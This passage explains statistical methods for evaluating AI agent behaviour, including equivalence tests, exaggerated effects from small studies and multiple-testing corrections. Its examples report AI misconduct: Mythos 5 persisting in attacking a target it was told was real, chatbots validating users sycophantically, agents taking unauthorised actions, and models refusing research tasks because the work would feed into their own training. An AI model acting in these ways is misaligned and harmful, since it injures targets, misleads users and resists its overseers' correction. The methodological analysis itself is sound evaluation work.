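Here p is the baseline rate and Δ is the margin. For a 5% risk of error in each direction, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, z_β/2 is 1.28 instead of 0.84, because chance variation in either direction can make the test fail. With a baseline of 10% and a margin of 2 points, the company needs 8.56 × 0.18 / 0.0004, or about 3,850 trials per arm, almost the same as the 3,840 needed to detect a 2-point rise.

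A non-inferiority test needs about 2,780 trials per arm, because it only has to rule out a change in one direction. Medical trials usually allow a 2.5% risk of error instead of 5%, which would raise the number to about 3,530.

At a rate near 10%, the company needs at least about 1,220 trials per arm to have any chance of passing the equivalence test. With 1,000, it would fail even if the two counts were identical, because the 90% interval would extend 2.2 points either side of zero. A small study therefore can't establish equivalence by failing to find a difference.

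The table shows four possible results with an observed baseline of 10% and a margin of 2 points.

| Trials per arm | Measured shift | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1.0 points | −1.3 to +3.3 | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 | +0.3 points | −0.8 to +1.4 | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | +2.5 points | +1.3 to +3.7 | Yes | Not shown |
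| 40,000 | +0.8 points | +0.4 to +1.2 | Yes | Yes |

Neither of the first two results is significant, but only the second supports a claim that nothing important changed. In the last row, the instructions almost certainly have an effect, but it is too small for the company to care about.

All these sample sizes assume the true shift is zero. If the new instructions raise the rate by 1 point, the company has to distinguish a 1-point rise from a 2-point rise, and a non-inferiority test needs about 11,600 trials per arm.

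The company must choose the margin before it sees the data, because otherwise it could always pick one just wide enough to pass. The margin should depend on how much harm is acceptable. If the agent does a million jobs a year, a 2-point rise means 20,000 more unauthorised actions. If the company changes the instructions ten times and accepts a rise of just under 2 points each time, the rate could go from 10% to almost 30%. Comparing every new version with the original would prevent this.

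A 2-point margin is also far too wide for rare behaviour, since it would allow a rate of 0.1% to rise to almost 2.1%. If the true rate is still 0.1%, showing that it hasn't doubled takes about 26,000 trials per arm.

### Two results that are not equally reassuring

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared four chatbots' answers on their public websites with the same models' answers through an API. One set of 1,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong. A grading model marked whether each answer validated the poster and whether it accepted their framing of the conflict.

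ChatGPT validated the person in 96.2% of API answers and, across three repetitions, in 96.0% to 96.9% of website answers. DeepSeek accepted the person's framing in 62.0% of API answers and 61.9% to 63.8% of website answers. The difference between API and website answers was not significant for either model in any repetition.

Klem and Peters give their intervals as odds ratios, which can be converted roughly into percentage points. For ChatGPT, the 90% interval stays within 2 points of zero in all three repetitions, so each would have passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. For DeepSeek, the interval in the second repetition runs from about −0.9 to +4.4 points, so a moderate rise remains possible. ChatGPT's intervals are narrower mostly because its baseline rate is 96%, compared with 62% for DeepSeek, and an outcome varies less when its rate is close to 100%.

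The grader adds uncertainty. Two people agreed on the framing of 83 answers, and the published agreement figures imply that the grader correctly flagged 19 of the 25 cases they identified but wrongly flagged 24 of the other 58. If it were equally accurate in both conditions, the flagged rate would change by only about a third as much as the true rate. The upper end of DeepSeek's interval would then correspond to a true rise of about 13 points.

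Researchers sometimes treat two effects as equal because their estimates are similar. Jittham compared three models that reason before answering with three that don't, and described the effect of pressure as nearly identical in the two groups, at +11.3 and +11.0 points. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between those effects would run from about −7 to +8 points. Reasoning could make a model substantially more or less resistant to pressure, and this study could miss it.

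### Why significant results from small studies are exaggerated

Small studies can also mislead when they find a significant change. If the instructions raise the rate from 10% to 12% and the company runs 610 trials per arm, the test has only 20% power. A measured shift must be at least 3.5 points to be significant, so the company can detect the 2-point rise only when chance makes it look much larger.

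Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this a *Type M error* (M for magnitude) in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). They measured it with the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. They also defined a *Type S error*, a significant result with the wrong sign.

The ratio of the average significant result to the true shift depends only on the power and the significance threshold. At 20% power, the true shift is about 1.12 standard errors from zero. Results beyond the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors average about 2.52 standard errors in size, which is about 2.3 times the true shift. The company's significant results would therefore average 4.5 points.

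| Trials per arm | Power | Average size of a significant shift | Exaggeration ratio | Significant shifts with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 10% | 7.4 points | 3.7 | 4.5% |
| 610 | 20% | 4.5 points | 2.3 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 3.6 points | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1,880 | 50% | 2.8 points | 1.4 | Under 0.1% |
| 3,840 | 80% | 2.3 points | 1.1 | Under 0.1% |

The winner's curse described earlier came from choosing the best-looking of ten versions. Here there is only one version, and the exaggeration comes from noticing only significant results. If the company reported every result, the average would be correct.

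An exaggerated estimate can also make the next study too small. If the company plans a follow-up to detect a rise of 4.5 points, the formula gives about 830 trials per arm, which leaves only a 26% chance of detecting the real 2-point rise. The company will probably find no significant change and may wrongly dismiss the first result as a fluke. Gelman and Carlin recommend planning around an effect size that is plausible on other evidence, such as earlier research, instead of the estimate from a small study.

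### Testing twenty behaviours at once

A change in instructions may affect many behaviours, so the company might also check for lying, deleting files, leaking private data and so on. If it checks 20 behaviours that haven't changed, and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Bonferroni's correction lowers the threshold for each p-value from 5% to 0.25%, which raises z_α/2 from 1.96 to 3.02. The number of trials needed is proportional to (z_α/2 + z_β)², which rises from 7.85 to 14.94, so the company needs 1.9 times as many. Detecting the shift from 10% to 12% then takes about 7,300 trials per arm instead of 3,840. The company can use the same trials for all 20 behaviours if the same jobs give the agent a chance to show all of them.

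If the company applies the correction but still runs 3,840 trials per arm, the test's power falls from 80% to 41%. The exaggeration ratio rises from 1.1 to 1.3, because a result has to be larger to count as significant.

A company that wants to show that none of the 20 behaviours has become worse doesn't need to lower the threshold if all 20 tests must pass, for the reason given earlier for a model that must pass every capability test. But if each non-inferiority test has 80% power and the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is only about 1%, even if nothing has changed. To have an 80% chance of passing them all, the company needs 98.9% power on each test. With a 10% baseline and a 2-point margin, that takes about 7,000 trials per arm instead of 2,780.

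Klem and Peters planned their study to detect a difference between 50% and 57%, which takes 796 responses per condition before any correction for multiple tests. They then corrected for 12 tests, which would raise the requirement to about 1,390. This calculation doesn't fully match their design, because they used the same 1,000 prompts in both conditions and ran each one three times on the websites.

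Gemini accepted the person's framing less often on its website than through the API, by 5.2, 3.0 and 5.2 points in the three repetitions. The second difference had a p-value of about 0.047, which is significant without the correction but not with it. If the true difference was 4.5 points, each repetition had only about a 50% chance of passing the corrected threshold, so the mixed results don't show that the difference disappeared in the second repetition.

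In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) faced both low statistical power and multiple tests. They studied notes that AI systems keep about their users, which models may interpret differently. They had a model rewrite ambiguous notes more clearly and, in a further step, state any emotion explicitly. They then scored the agreement between three models' answers from 0 to 1, using 172 invented notes for facts and 86 for emotions.

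Clearer wording raised agreement on facts by 0.009, with a 95% interval of −0.014 to +0.033. Vadnere and Lonarkar estimated that the study could reliably detect only gains of about 0.033 or more. Detecting a gain of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many notes, or roughly 1,700 to 2,600. They concluded that they couldn't tell a small benefit from none, but the interval makes a large benefit unlikely. A developer who had decided in advance that only a gain of 0.05 would justify the extra work could conclude that it wasn't justified.

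For emotions, the full rewriting process raised agreement by 0.050, with a p-value of 0.010. This was above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083 for six comparisons, so the result was not significant. It was also not significant under two corrections that are usually less strict. *Holm's method* uses the same threshold for the smallest p-value but a looser one for each larger p-value. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, instead of the chance of any false alarm.

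The gain in emotional agreement may still be real but is probably exaggerated. If the true gain were 0.03, a study of this size would reach the 5% significance threshold about 36% of the time, and the estimates that reached it would average about 0.05. Vadnere and Lonarkar also checked the averages during data collection. After 43 notes, the step that made emotions explicit seemed to have no effect or a slightly negative one, but by the end it accounted for most of the gain. Anyone who stopped when the results looked convincing, without using a sequential test, could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

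### Telling a model that its target is real

The AI Security Institute's replay of its July 2026 incident produced a more extreme result. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every trial, even after Järviniemi and colleagues made 16 edits to its progress summary indicating that its target was a real person. They ran 25 simulated trials at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16, starting each trial just before the model submitted its malicious code.

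The attack rate didn't change as the researchers added evidence. When they asked the model directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope.

Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 trials with all 16 edits, so the formula used earlier for a run of failures gives a lower limit of 88.7% on its attack rate under those conditions. If it always attacks without the edits, the evidence could have reduced the rate by up to about 11 points and these trials could still have shown no change.

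The design could have missed a larger reduction. If the model attacked in all 25 trials without edits, it would have to not attack in at least six of the 25 trials with edits for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test. The true attack rate would have to fall by about 30 percentage points to give an 80% chance of that result. Reliably detecting a 5-point fall would take about 160 trials at each level.

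Even if telling Mythos 5 that its target was real reduced the attack rate by 11 points, the model would still attack in 89% of trials. The trials are therefore good evidence that telling the model this wasn't an adequate safeguard in this situation, but weak evidence that it had no effect. All 25 trials continued the same original run, so they provide little evidence about how the model would respond in other situations.

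Twenty-five trials were enough to detect a large effect. When the summary also told Mythos 5 not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 trials, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 31% for the attack rate. If the model would otherwise always attack, the instruction reduced the rate by at least 69 percentage points.

Starting the runs just before the attack made such changes much easier to detect. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 original runs, or 21%. If the researchers had instead started 25 runs in each arm from the beginning of the task, and the extra evidence had stopped these actions completely, Fisher's test would still have missed the change more than half the time.

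Some reports leave out the numbers needed for such calculations. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models as research assistants at a simulated AI company. In some scenarios the research would change the assistant itself, and in others a different model. Which model the research would change made no difference to the models' overall refusal rate.

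The report gives refusal rates but not the number of runs behind them, so readers can't calculate how large a difference the test could have missed. At a refusal rate near 50%, 100 independent runs per version could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, and 1,000 runs could detect about 6. The model conducting the test could also go back and try a different approach, so the runs may include several versions of the same conversation, which aren't independent trials.

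The transcripts suggest that the threat of being changed mattered in some cases. Two models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, sometimes refused on the grounds that they shouldn't take part in their own training. They might have refused those tasks anyway, for other reasons, if the research had concerned a different model, or the threat might have caused too few extra refusals to affect the overall rate.
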